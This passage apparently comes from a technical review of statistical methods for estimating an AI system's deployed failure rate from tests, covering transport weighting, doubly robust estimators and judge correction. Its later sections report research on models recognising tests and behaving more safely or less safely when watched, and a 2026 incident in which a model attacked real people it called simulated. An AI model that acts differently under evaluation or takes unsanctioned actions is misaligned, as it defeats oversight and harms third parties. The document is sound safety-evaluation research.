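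Calibration matters more than AUROC for estimating a deployed failure rate, because the evaluator needs the average prediction to be right. An average error of 3.7 percentage points on 5% of use would change the estimated deployed rate by less than 0.2 points. But that error was measured on models that answered between 16% and 90% of the questions wrongly, and the error on a particular benchmark could be larger. An evaluator can't assume that the method would distinguish a safety failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

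Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline in accuracy on new benchmarks to gaps in their data, since some benchmarks combine demands in ways the others don't. They expect a more varied set of questions to restore most of it, but they have not yet tested this.

Good predictions within one benchmark are therefore only weak evidence about new kinds of task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.841 for predicting success on held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, using only properties of the problem. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts coding success on held-out tasks and for new combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model act as an agent. Both results are useful for interpolation, but long tasks with tools could differ from the assistant's coding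 tests more than coding problems differ from each other. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses a design that would help here, scoring predictions for new items from observed tasks separately from predictions for tasks the model has never tried.

Results for agents also vary between task families. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Bandel and colleagues (2026) of agents on six varied benchmarks. The correlation between agents' rankings on two benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Patel and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge benchmarks by their predictive validity, meaning how well their rankings predict rankings elsewhere.

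They also report results from a 149-team competition in which agents carried out industrial maintenance tasks. For planning tasks, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams, but average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tests. For execution tasks, the correlation was −0.13, but this is weak evidence because it covers only 13 teams.

The fall in planning scores shows why rank correlations aren't enough to judge safety. If every model failed twice as often in a new context, their ranks would stay the same, but the deployed failure rate would rise. Patel and colleagues report a large difference between contexts on another maintenance benchmark, where the pass rate was 84.1% on tasks about bearings and 42.7% on tasks about motors, with the same task format. To predict the failure rate on motors correctly, a developer who tested only bearings would have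 had to assume that failures were 3.6 times as common on motors.

### Flexible and structured models

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a structured theory extrapolates better than flexible machine learning. The models predicted the certain payment that people consider as good as a lottery, meaning a chance of a prize. The data came from 44 groups of people in 14 studies. The structured models were two theories of risk preference, and the flexible ones were a random forest and kernel regression, which bases predictions on similar lotteries.

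Within a group, both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 cases, but the better theory's average error was only 1.06 times that of the random forest. When Andrews and colleagues fitted the models to one group and predicted another, the theories did better, and the upper ends of the flexible methods' error ranges were about twice as high as those of the theories.

In data from 30 countries, where people had valued almost exactly the same lotteries, the two kinds of model had similar prediction errors in new countries. But when the models had to predict values for new lotteries, the theories had an even larger advantage than in the main analysis. Overfitting to the quirks of one group therefore can't fully explain the theories' advantage. The theories also generalized better to new lotteries.

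For an AI evaluator, new users asking for familiar tasks resemble new people valuing familiar lotteries, and an untested kind of task resembles a new lottery. This comparison favours a structured outcome model for long tasks that use tools, such as one based on the number of steps and the chance of recovering from a mistake. Zhou and colleagues' results point in a similar direction, although their best predictor was itself a random forest, which beat the other random forest because its features were more meaningful. Neither study shows that a particular theory of AI failures is correct, and AI safety has no theory as well tested as those for lotteries.

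Andrews and colleagues also show how to use hidden-group experiments to forecast the error in a new domain. The evaluator repeatedly fits a model to one domain, predicts another, and collects the errors. With 44 domains, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those errors will contain the error in a new domain at least 86% of the time. The guarantee requires the new domain to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing known in advance sets it apart. Long tasks with tools fail that requirement if the developer left them out because they were hard to run. They also have a version for new domains that are known to be different, but the evaluator has to know, or put a limit on, how different they are.

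### Features that the model leaves out

An outcome model may also extrapolate badly because it lacks an important feature, as when a doubly robust estimate overstated GPT-4.1's performance on altered mathematics problems. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* derives a limit on this error:

|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

σ is the typical size of the outcome model's prediction errors on the tests, and ν is the typical size of the transport weights, both measured as root-mean-squares. C_Y measures how much of the prediction error the missing features would explain, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two effects are related. An evaluator can calculate σ and ν from the data but has to assume values for the rest. One way to choose the assumed values is to hide an available feature and measure how much this changes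 the two fitted models.

Because failures are rare, even a weak missing feature can cause an error that is large relative to the measured contribution. For the assistant's three tested contexts, σ is about 19 points and ν is about 1.4, so their product is about 27 points. If ρ × C_Y × C_D were only 0.03, the error could be as large as 0.8 points, nearly half of the measured contribution of 1.7 points.

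In the mathematics experiment, the bound contained GPT-4.1's true performance once the assumed strength of the missing features was high enough. That strength had to be much higher when the problems' logic had changed than when only surface details had. Yet most of the text models used to compare the problems showed almost perfect overlap between the originals and those with changed logic. Good overlap may therefore mean that the selection model has missed an important difference.

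The method still requires overlap. If tool use is the missing feature and no test used tools, the correct weight for tasks that use tools is infinite. C_D is then infinite too, so the bound places no limit on the error.

### Predicting safety failures

Most of these AI experiments predicted whether a model can do a task. Safety failures also depend on what the model tends to do, and such tendencies might carry over between tasks either more or less reliably than abilities do. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations, covering behaviour such as deception and cheating on tasks. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce, but a model's rank on one evaluation is usually a weak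 predictor of its rank on another.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that good behaviour in one area can spread to others. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of one model's training data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one trained on the standard data on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. It did significantly worse on one. This supports a guess that extra safety training has helped in an untested context, but it doesn't show how often the model still fails there.

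These predictions are hard to check when failures are rare. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, had to drop nine comparisons because the model never showed the behaviour in any test condition. On an evaluation of harmful actions such as blackmail, several recent models had no failures in 24 conditions with 20 samples each. If those 480 runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The hidden results would have been consistent with an outcome model that predicted zero or one that predicted 0.1%. Hiding a group can reveal large errors in predictions of common failures, but doing the same for rare failures takes far more tests.

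No one appears to have published an experiment that hides a whole family of safety tests, predicts its failure rate from the other families, and measures the error. A developer that already has results from many families of tests could run one with little extra work.

### Outside information about an AI system

Zivich and colleagues suggest building the outside model from varied sources, including expert panels and studies of treatments that work in similar ways. An AI evaluator could use incident records and results from similar tools and earlier models.

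Incident records come from real use, but they count only the failures that someone noticed and reported. Suppose users reported 40 deleted files from 100,000 long tasks with an earlier assistant. The reported failure rate would be 0.04%, but if users reported only one deletion in 50, the true rate would be 2%. If the records also omit the number of tasks, they can show that a failure happens but not how often.

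Results from similar tools avoid the reporting problem if the developer graded every run. But the difference between bearings and motors shows how much results can vary even when tasks look alike. In one study that Patel and colleagues review, changing how the scaffold organised an agent's work also raised its pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. Tests of the same AI model in another product could therefore give the wrong rate for the assistant.

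An earlier model may be the best source, because the developer can compare it with the new one in every tested context. Suppose the earlier assistant failed 2% of the time in chat, 4% in coding and 12% in medical advice, and graded logs show that it failed 30% of the time on long tasks with tools. Suppose also that the new assistant fails half as often in each tested context. If the same ratio holds for long tasks with tools, which were not tested, the new assistant will fail on 15% of them, and its deployed failure rate will be 2.45%.

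*Prediction-powered Generalization of Causal Inferences* (2024) recommends using an outside model in this flexible way. Its predictions become an extra feature in the new outcome model, which can learn to halve or ignore them. The alternative is to learn the difference between the two models and add it as a correction. In this example the difference is 1 point for chat, 2 for coding and 6 for medical advice, so there is no obvious correction for long tasks with tools. If the outside predictions are noise, a correction is even harder to learn, whereas a good learning algorithm would ignore the extra feature.

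This protects the evaluator only from outside information whose flaws show up in the tested contexts. The new assistant might halve the failure rate everywhere except on long tasks, where greater independence gives it more chances to do damage. Users might also give a more capable assistant harder jobs, so its long tasks would be harder than those in the earlier logs.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares methods that use other models' results to estimate a new model's full benchmark score from its answers to a tenth of the questions. When the other models came from the weakest 50% or 70% and the new ones from the strongest 30%, most of the methods did worse than averaging the new model's results on a random sample of questions. A doubly robust estimator did best, although it did worse than the other methods when the two groups of models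 were similar. It could use the new model's own answers to correct predictions based on weaker models, but the assistant's developer has no such answers for long tasks with tools.

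## Experiments on AI ratings collected from a biased sample

Another way to check the doubly robust estimator is to take ratings of AI outputs whose true average is known, bias the sample, and try to recover that average. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues do this in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, the closest published application of the estimator to AI evaluation. They estimate the average rating that a target population would give an AI system's replies. Their ratings come from a different mix of people and conversations, and some raters drop out before finishing. If people rate each reply as safe or unsafe, this average gives the failure rate as judged by the target population.

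They also use persona ratings, for which a language model is given a person's gender, race, age and education and asked to rate a reply as that person would. These ratings are cheap enough to collect for every reply in both populations, but they may not match what people think. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that AI judges' errors can be systematic, in which case averaging more ratings won't remove them.

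### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a common way to combine many machine ratings with a few human ones. Write Y for a human rating and Ŷ for the machine's rating of the same reply. Then

estimate = mean over the target of Ŷ + mean over the human-rated sample of (Y − Ŷ).

This is the doubly robust formula with the machine's rating as the outcome model and every weight set to 1. It works when the human-rated sample is a random sample of the target, because the machine's average error is then the same in both. PPI++, a later version, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the machine's ratings, and RePPI recalibrates those ratings against the human ones. Both still assume that the two samples come from the same population and that whether a rating is missing does not depend on the rater or the reply.

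Suppose the assistant's developer has an automatic grader that misses half the failures in medical advice but makes no other mistakes. In the three tested contexts, which make up 95% of use, the true failure rate is 1.79% and the grader's estimate is 1.47%. The grader misses 15 of the 38 failures in the 1,000 tests, so PPI adds 1.5 points and gives an estimate of 2.97%. This is further from the true rate than the grader's estimate, because medical advice is half of the tests but only about a tenth of use. Weighting each missed failure by 0.21, to match medical advice's share of use, reduces the correction to 0.32 points and gives the correct estimate of 1.79%.

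### Learning the weights directly

Guerdan and colleagues restore the weights. They also use the persona rating as one feature among several in the outcome model, which can learn to discount it. Their weights also account for raters who drop out. If a kind of reply is 3 times as common in the target as in the rated sample, and only half the people assigned to rate it finish, each completed rating has a weight of 3 / 0.5 = 6.

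The obvious way to calculate these weights is to estimate the two numbers separately and divide. But when the number underneath is small, a small error in it has a large effect. If the true chance of finishing is 4% and the fitted model predicts 2%, the weight doubles. The "Riesz loss" avoids the division by fitting the weights in one step. The evaluator chooses the function β that minimises

mean over the source of C × β(x)² − 2 × mean over the target of β(x),

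where C is 1 for a completed rating and 0 otherwise. Minimising this is equivalent to minimising the average squared difference between β and the true weights over the completed ratings. If you expand that squared difference, the only term that mixes β with the true weights is the average of their product, and this equals the target average of β. The evaluator can therefore fit the weights without ever observing a correct one.

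In the four-context example, everyday chat is 20% of the tests and 60% of use. If every test has a grade, chat's part of the loss is 0.2β² − 1.2β, which is lowest at β = 3, the correct transport weight. Long tasks with tools are 5% of use and none of the tests, so their part is −0.1β, which keeps falling as β grows, and nothing in the data limits that weight. A neural network would still produce a finite weight, but it would depend on the network's design and how long it trained.

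Text makes any kind of weighting harder. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* argues that the main difficulty in adjusting AI judges for a change of population is representing the text, and that existing methods can fail because the representation contains too much information. Guerdan and colleagues use a small language model to turn each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, then compress the list to 15 features. Their results were stable with 12 or more features.

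### Three data sets with known answers

To measure errors, Guerdan and colleagues needed data sets with a known target average and a bias they could control.

| Data set | Rated sample | Target | Source of the "human" ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2,500 simulated cases | 2,500 simulated cases with a different mix of features | A formula plus random noise |
| PRISM | Real conversations on controversial topics | Real conversations with no set topic | GPT-5, rating helpfulness from 1 to 100 |
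| DICES | Real conversations with one type of harm | Real conversations with several types of harm | People, rating safety from 1 to 4 |

Only DICES has ratings from people. For PRISM, Guerdan and colleagues used GPT-5 to simulate raters with different demographic profiles and treated its ratings as the ground truth. The PRISM results therefore show how well the estimator recovers GPT-5's average rating, which may be easier to predict than people's.

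They varied the difference between the two populations by replacing some of the rated conversations with conversations of the target type and by changing the mix of raters. At the extreme, 65% of the source raters had a college degree, compared with 38% in the target, and 24% were 45 or older, compared with 42%. Dropout also varied, over a range that included the rates in the original data sets. In DICES, 15.4% of raters failed attention checks, and in PRISM, 6.9% of participants gave no ratings after the opening survey.

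In the main comparisons, Guerdan and colleagues created the persona ratings by adding error to the "human" ratings, so they could control the persona ratings' quality. They ran 40 trials for each setting and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true average. With 40 trials, a method whose true coverage is 95% will often score anywhere from about 88% to 100% in a single setting, so the averages over all settings are more informative.

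| Method | Interval coverage, synthetic | Interval coverage, PRISM | Interval coverage, DICES | Average error on PRISM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1.30 |
| Persona ratings only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.00 |
| Weighting only | 0% | 0% | 7% | 25.49 |
| Outcome model only | 44% | 2% | 4% | 0.83 |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% | 1.03 |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% | 0.63 |
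| Doubly robust, weights by division | 85% | 82% | 32% | 0.68 |
| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | 100% | 93% | 86% | 0.46 |

The Riesz version was the most accurate on all three data sets. The version that got its weights by dividing two estimates is also doubly robust, but it did worse on DICES than RePPI, which ignores the bias in the sample. The way the evaluator fits the weights can therefore matter as much as the formula that uses them.

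Some of the improvement in interval coverage came from wider intervals. On DICES, the Riesz intervals were 0.09 points wide on average, compared with 0.05 for RePPI. But the Riesz estimates were also more accurate, with an average error of 0.02, compared with 0.04 for RePPI.

Weighting alone had an average error of more than 25 points on PRISM, about 20 times that of the unadjusted average, possibly because the fitted weights did not average 1. If they averaged 0.7, for example, weighting would turn a mean rating of 80 into 56. The doubly robust estimator applies its weights to prediction errors, which are much smaller than the ratings, so the same mistake adds far less error to its estimate.

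### Where the intervals fail

The 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time, so they missed it about three times as often as they should. This result is the most relevant one for an evaluator because DICES is the most realistic of the three data sets. One possible cause of the low coverage is that the standard error formula treats ratings as independent, although 25 people rated each conversation. If people tend to agree about a conversation, the formula makes the intervals too narrow.

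Guerdan and colleagues report valid intervals when the difference between the populations was moderate and the persona ratings were good. On PRISM and DICES, good ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the "human" ones. Real language models had lower correlations on DICES, including 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini. Several of them still gave interval coverage similar to that of the artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6, so coverage doesn't depend only on correlation. The estimator also beat RePPI with every real model they tested.

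The choice of fitted models is another reason for caution. Guerdan and colleagues chose a smaller neural network partly because it improved interval coverage across different sizes of shift. An evaluator with real deployment data couldn't choose a model this way, because measuring coverage requires knowing the true value.

A method can also score well by accident. In the synthetic data, some of the simpler methods improved as more raters dropped out, because the remaining ratings happened to resemble the target.

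### Conversations with no ratings

The proofs in the appendix make two positivity assumptions. Every kind of rater and reply in the rated sample must have some chance of yielding a completed rating, and the transport weight must be finite throughout the target. The theorem behind the confidence intervals also requires the combined weights to have an upper limit.

The synthetic data easily meet these conditions. They have five yes-or-no features. With the settings in the appendix, the rarest combination of features makes up about 1% of the source, or roughly 26 of the 2,500 cases before dropout. The largest transport weight is about 13, whereas long tasks with tools get a weight of 50 when only one of the assistant's 1,000 tests covers them.

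In the other two data sets, the setting closest to an untested context is the one where the rated sample includes no conversations of the target type. Guerdan and colleagues plot interval coverage against the size of the difference between the populations, but they don't report a separate result for this setting. Even a good result there would be weak evidence about long tasks with tools. A conversation with two types of harm may resemble rated conversations that each have one of them, and the rated and unrated conversations may overlap after compression to 15 features. An outcome model can then work by interpolating between rated conversations.

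The experiments provide evidence about how the estimator performs in contexts with too few ratings, but not in a context with no ratings and no similar rated conversations. In that case, the estimator relies entirely on the outcome model. A direct test would remove every conversation about one kind of harm from the rated sample, keep those conversations in the target, and check that no similar ones remained in the sample.

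### When the new system writes different replies

Transport weights adjust for a change in the mix of contexts, but a developer may also want to reuse graded replies from an old system to evaluate a new one. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) study this in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They collected five systems' replies to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 supplied the scores treated as the true quality, so both sets of ratings came from language models.

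To reweight the old system's replies, they divide the probability that the new system would write a given reply by the probability that the old one would. They estimate these probabilities by running the finished reply through each model and recording the probability it assigns to each word. One of the five systems was the old system with a different random seed, so its weights should all have been close to 1 and its effective sample size close to 100%. Its effective sample size was 26%, which suggests that the estimated probabilities were unreliable. The other three new systems had effective sample sizes below 1%.

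Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%. The estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. With an effective sample size of 95%, the weights typically differ from their average by only about 22%. Every new system's estimate is therefore close to the old system's unweighted average, which contains almost no information about which new system is better.

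Their explanation is that the old system rarely writes the kind of reply that is typical of the new one. They define typical replies as the 90% that the new system finds least surprising. Only 19% of the old system's replies were typical of a larger Llama model, and 49% were typical of the same model with a different system prompt. They prove that the standard error of a weighted estimate can't fall below

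(σ × α / √(βn)) × √(1 + χ²),

where α is the share of the new system's replies that are typical, β is the share of the old system's replies that fall in the same region, σ is the smallest amount of noise in the scores there, and χ² measures how differently the two systems' replies are distributed within it. For the larger model, α / √β is 0.9 / √0.19, or about 2. Landesberg and Narayan report a total factor of 24, so most of it must come from the χ² term. Counting how often the old system writes typical replies would therefore greatly understate the problem.

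The best approach was to run each new system on the prompts, score the new replies with the cheap judge, and correct the judge using a small sample of GPT-5 scores. When the correction also accounted for reply length, this approach put 94.4% of pairs in the right order. The doubly robust version, which added the weighted old replies, ordered 94.1% correctly. OpenAI's simulation of deployment follows the same principle.

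Weights helped Guerdan and colleagues but did not help here, probably because this problem is much larger. A model can learn weights for 15 features from a few thousand examples, but the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. An evaluator should therefore use weights to correct the mix of contexts, and run the new model to find out what it does in each one.

### Checking whether a judge transfers

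The method Landesberg and Narayan prefer doesn't use weights, but the correction to the judge's scores still has to apply to the new system. For example, a judge that scores long replies too highly will overrate a new system that writes longer replies. They therefore propose an audit in which the evaluator obtains 50 to 200 trusted scores for each new system and tests whether the judge's corrected scores are right on average.

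Three of the four new systems passed. The fourth had been made unhelpful on purpose, and the corrected judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge still ranked that system last, but a developer using the score to decide whether it met a quality threshold would have been badly misled. In a separate experiment with programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own solutions by 0.065.

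The audit lets an evaluator check an assumption that they would otherwise have to defend by argument, but it is weak when failures are rare. Suppose long tasks with tools make up 5% of use and fail 20% of the time, and a judge misses half of those failures. The judge then misses one such failure in every 200 interactions, so a random audit of 200 interactions would contain about one miss. A single miss wouldn't show that the judge was unreliable on those tasks, so the evaluator would need to audit them separately.

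The confidence interval must also account for uncertainty in the correction. Intervals based on the raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 runs. Intervals that treated the fitted correction as exact contained the true value 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the amount of data. Refitting the correction in each of 2,000 bootstrap samples and applying a PPI-style adjustment raised this to 93% to 99%.

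*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge differently, by assuming that it catches the same share of failures, and wrongly flags the same share of good replies, in every data set. Then

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

If a judge flags 80% of failures, 1% of good replies and 2.4% of all deployed interactions, the estimated failure rate is (2.4 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 1.8%. The formula still works if failures are more common in the tests than in deployment, as they usually are in safety evaluation.

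Landesberg and Narayan compared the two corrections on the task of predicting which of two replies people preferred. When the sample used for the correction matched the test data, their method gave intervals about a ninth as wide as the other's. They then changed the share of pairs in which the first reply won to 30% or 70% in that sample, but left it at about 51% in the test data. Their method was then wrong by 14 points, while the other stayed within 1 point on average. An evaluator who uses their method to correct a judge with tests that contain unusually many failures would risk overstating the deployed failure rate.

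The other method also has difficulty with rare failures. In the example above, if the false-alarm rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, the estimated failure rate would be 2.4% instead of 1.8%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 good replies with trusted grades.

### When earlier decisions determine which outcomes exist

Ulichney and Coston study a problem similar to raters dropping out. A bank learns whether people repay loans only if it lends to them, and a hospital may learn whether a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders a test. These are called selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. The formula for a model's average loss in the target population multiplies two weights:

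target loss = source average of [transport weight × (D / chance of having a label) × loss],

where D is 1 if the record has a label and 0 otherwise. Their doubly robust estimator combines this with an outcome model. In experiments on intensive-care records, it tracked the true loss more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. It also did better than simpler methods that corrected for both.

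AI developers can create selective labels themselves. If human reviewers see only the conversations that an automatic filter flags, an unflagged conversation has no chance of getting a label. Ulichney and Coston's method requires the chance of getting a label to stay above some positive minimum, so it can't estimate how many failures the filter misses. Sending a random 1% of unflagged conversations to reviewers would fix this, but each of those reviews would have a weight of 100 before any adjustment for deployment.

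The methods differ mainly in what they allow to change between the labelled sample and the target.

| Method | What can change | What has to stay the same | Must the labelled sample include every context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | Nothing | The whole population | Yes, through random sampling |
| *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* | Mix of raters and conversations, who drops out | Ratings for a given rater and conversation | Yes |
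| Ulichney and Coston | Mix of cases, which outcomes have labels | Outcomes for given features | Yes |
| Landesberg and Narayan, with new replies | The system that writes the replies | The corrected judge's average accuracy | No, but the judge has to transfer |
| *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* | How common failures are | The judge's catch and false-alarm rates | No, but the judge has to transfer |

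The last two methods can estimate the failure rate in an untested context if the developer has logs for the judge to read. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures in the tested contexts but only 30% in an untested one, long tasks with tools. If those tasks fail 20% of the time and the judge has no false alarms, it will flag 6% of them. Correcting for the 80% catch rate from the tested contexts gives a failure rate of 7.5% for these tasks, and an overall deployed failure rate of 2.1% instead of the true 2.7%. If people graded 100 of those logs, they would find about 20 failures, of which the judge would have missed about 14. This would show that the judge misses most failures in these tasks and give the developer a direct estimate of their failure rate.

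## Experiments on whether models behave the same in tests and in use

Grading a sample of logs would also show whether the assistant fails as often in everyday chat, coding and medical advice as it did in the tests of those contexts. Without these grades, the evaluator has to assume that the failure rates are the same (exchangeability), which may be false if the model can recognise tests. The test results can then make the model look either safer or less safe than it is in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, notes that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

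### Why reweighting cannot correct the error

Write μ₁(x) for the failure rate in tests of context x, and μ₀(x) for the rate in deployment. Even if both fitted models are perfect and every context has tests, the doubly robust estimator converges to the deployment average of μ₁. This leaves an error of

error = E[μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) | D = 0].

Transport weights change how much each test counts, but the weighted average still measures only behaviour in tests. If the odds of failure were twice as high in use as in tests, the assistant's three tested contexts would contribute 3.3 percentage points to the deployed failure rate, but the estimate would still be 1.7 even with the correct weights.

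The usual remedy for a failure of exchangeability is to record the missing feature, which here is whether the interaction is real use. But no test is real use, so the whole deployment population would then be untested. Test coverage would fall from 95% to zero, and the worst-case bounds would run from 0% to 100%. The formula for the bias from an untested group doesn't help either because, as Huang notes, the omitted feature can't be selection into the experiment itself. If it were, the untested share u would be 1, and the formula would divide by 1 − u, which is zero. The feature would also be the same throughout the target population, so it would explain none of the variation there and R² would be zero.

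A less drastic option is to record whether the model takes each interaction for a test, whether or not it is one. Let A = 1 if it does and A = 0 if it takes the interaction for real use. If the model's behaviour depends on A and not on whether the interaction is actually a test, exchangeability holds again for each combination of x and A. Positivity then requires that the model take some tests for real use in every context. If it recognises every test, the only deployed interactions with tested counterparts are those it mistakes for tests.

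### How often GPT-5.2 recognised tests

Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 using real ChatGPT conversations, simulated conversations that reused real users' messages, and conventional evaluations of mathematics, coding, and behaviour such as scheming and cheating on tasks. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as a test or real use. Two automatic monitors also checked the model's written reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, and the other looked for reasoning about how people oversee the model.

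| Measure | Conventional evaluations | Real conversations | Simulated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classified the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% | at most 14% |
| Model reasoned about oversight | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% | at most 0.3% |
| Model stated that it was in an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.8% (alignment evaluations only) | 0.018% | at most 0.05% |

The last column follows from their finding that all three rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

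The detector labels at most 1.1% of the conventional tests as real use, compared with about 95% of real conversations. If we use these labels as A, each test labeled as real use would need a transport weight of about 86, and 1,000 tests would have an effective sample size of about 12. This calculation is pessimistic because Williams and colleagues asked the detector directly whether each transcript was a test, and a model in the middle of a task may never make that classification.

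Evaluators could remove some of the clues, because the detector relied largely on obvious ones, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

Tasks with tools are harder to make realistic, because the test has to imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate these responses in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a second model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Realistic tests of long tasks with tools therefore seem possible,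 although the researchers had tuned the simulator to pass this kind of check.

Models may recognise some tests however realistic the surroundings are. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They distinguish clues in the environment that reveal a test from clues in the task itself, and suggest that clues in the task may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that models have not yet met in deployment. Deployment logs also contain no real examples of such tasks for evaluators to copy.

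The internal activity of open models also suggests that they distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts and correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a similar distinction in six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each model's best layer.

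But a probe may be detecting the format of a prompt. Heidari and colleagues compared ordinary chats with benchmark questions, which differ in many ways besides whether they are tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detection in open models gets substantially worse when researchers control for format.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it does in use. Recognition biases the estimated failure rate only if it changes the model's behaviour, and such a change is harder to measure than recognition.

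Some experiments alter the internal activity associated with recognising tests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* did this with several open models and measured how often they carried out harmful tasks. When the researchers made Qwen3 less aware of being tested, the rate rose from 20.1% to 41.8%. The same kind of change lowered QwQ's rate from 36.2% to 28.8%. If these changes imitate real use, ordinary tests would make Qwen3 look safer than it is and QwQ look more dangerous than it is. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a result like Qwen3's from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more.

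These experiments may exaggerate the effect of awareness, because altering a model to suppress awareness might also act directly on refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises this possibility and identifies neurons involved in both. If the alteration does weaken refusal directly, the altered model will fail more often than the unaltered one does in real use.

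Changing the prompt avoids this problem but introduces others. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, some ways of framing a request changed safety behaviour by 5 to 6 percentage points, though the effect depended on the wording and on the judge. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker in tests. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. So an evaluator who labels a test "deployment" can't assume the model will treat it as real use.

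The kind of test identified in a model's reasoning also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B's compliance on a safety benchmark was 24 to 46 points higher when its reasoning treated the request as a capability test than when it treated it as a safety test. A yes-or-no feature A would combine these two cases. If their proportions differed between two sets of tests, the failure rate could differ too, even with the same share of recognised tests.

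Evaluators often check whether a model writes that it is being tested, and some behaviour does change when it does. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Evaluation Faking* that a reasoning model sometimes recognised a safety test without prompting and then behaved more safely. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

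Discarding the tests in which a model mentions being tested is not enough, however. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, at least 93.9% of each model's responses stated no awareness of being tested, and the probe's score poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to state it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use a harmless programming convention more often in tests. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the main model's reasoning, it still used the convention 7 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment. For a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts without stated awareness, but calls this "far from enough" to settle whether the model would behave the same way outside the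 audit.

### An agent told that its target was real

A security incident in July 2026 let researchers study the opposite error, in which a model mistakes real people for part of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and with safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and described the people it was targeting as simulated.

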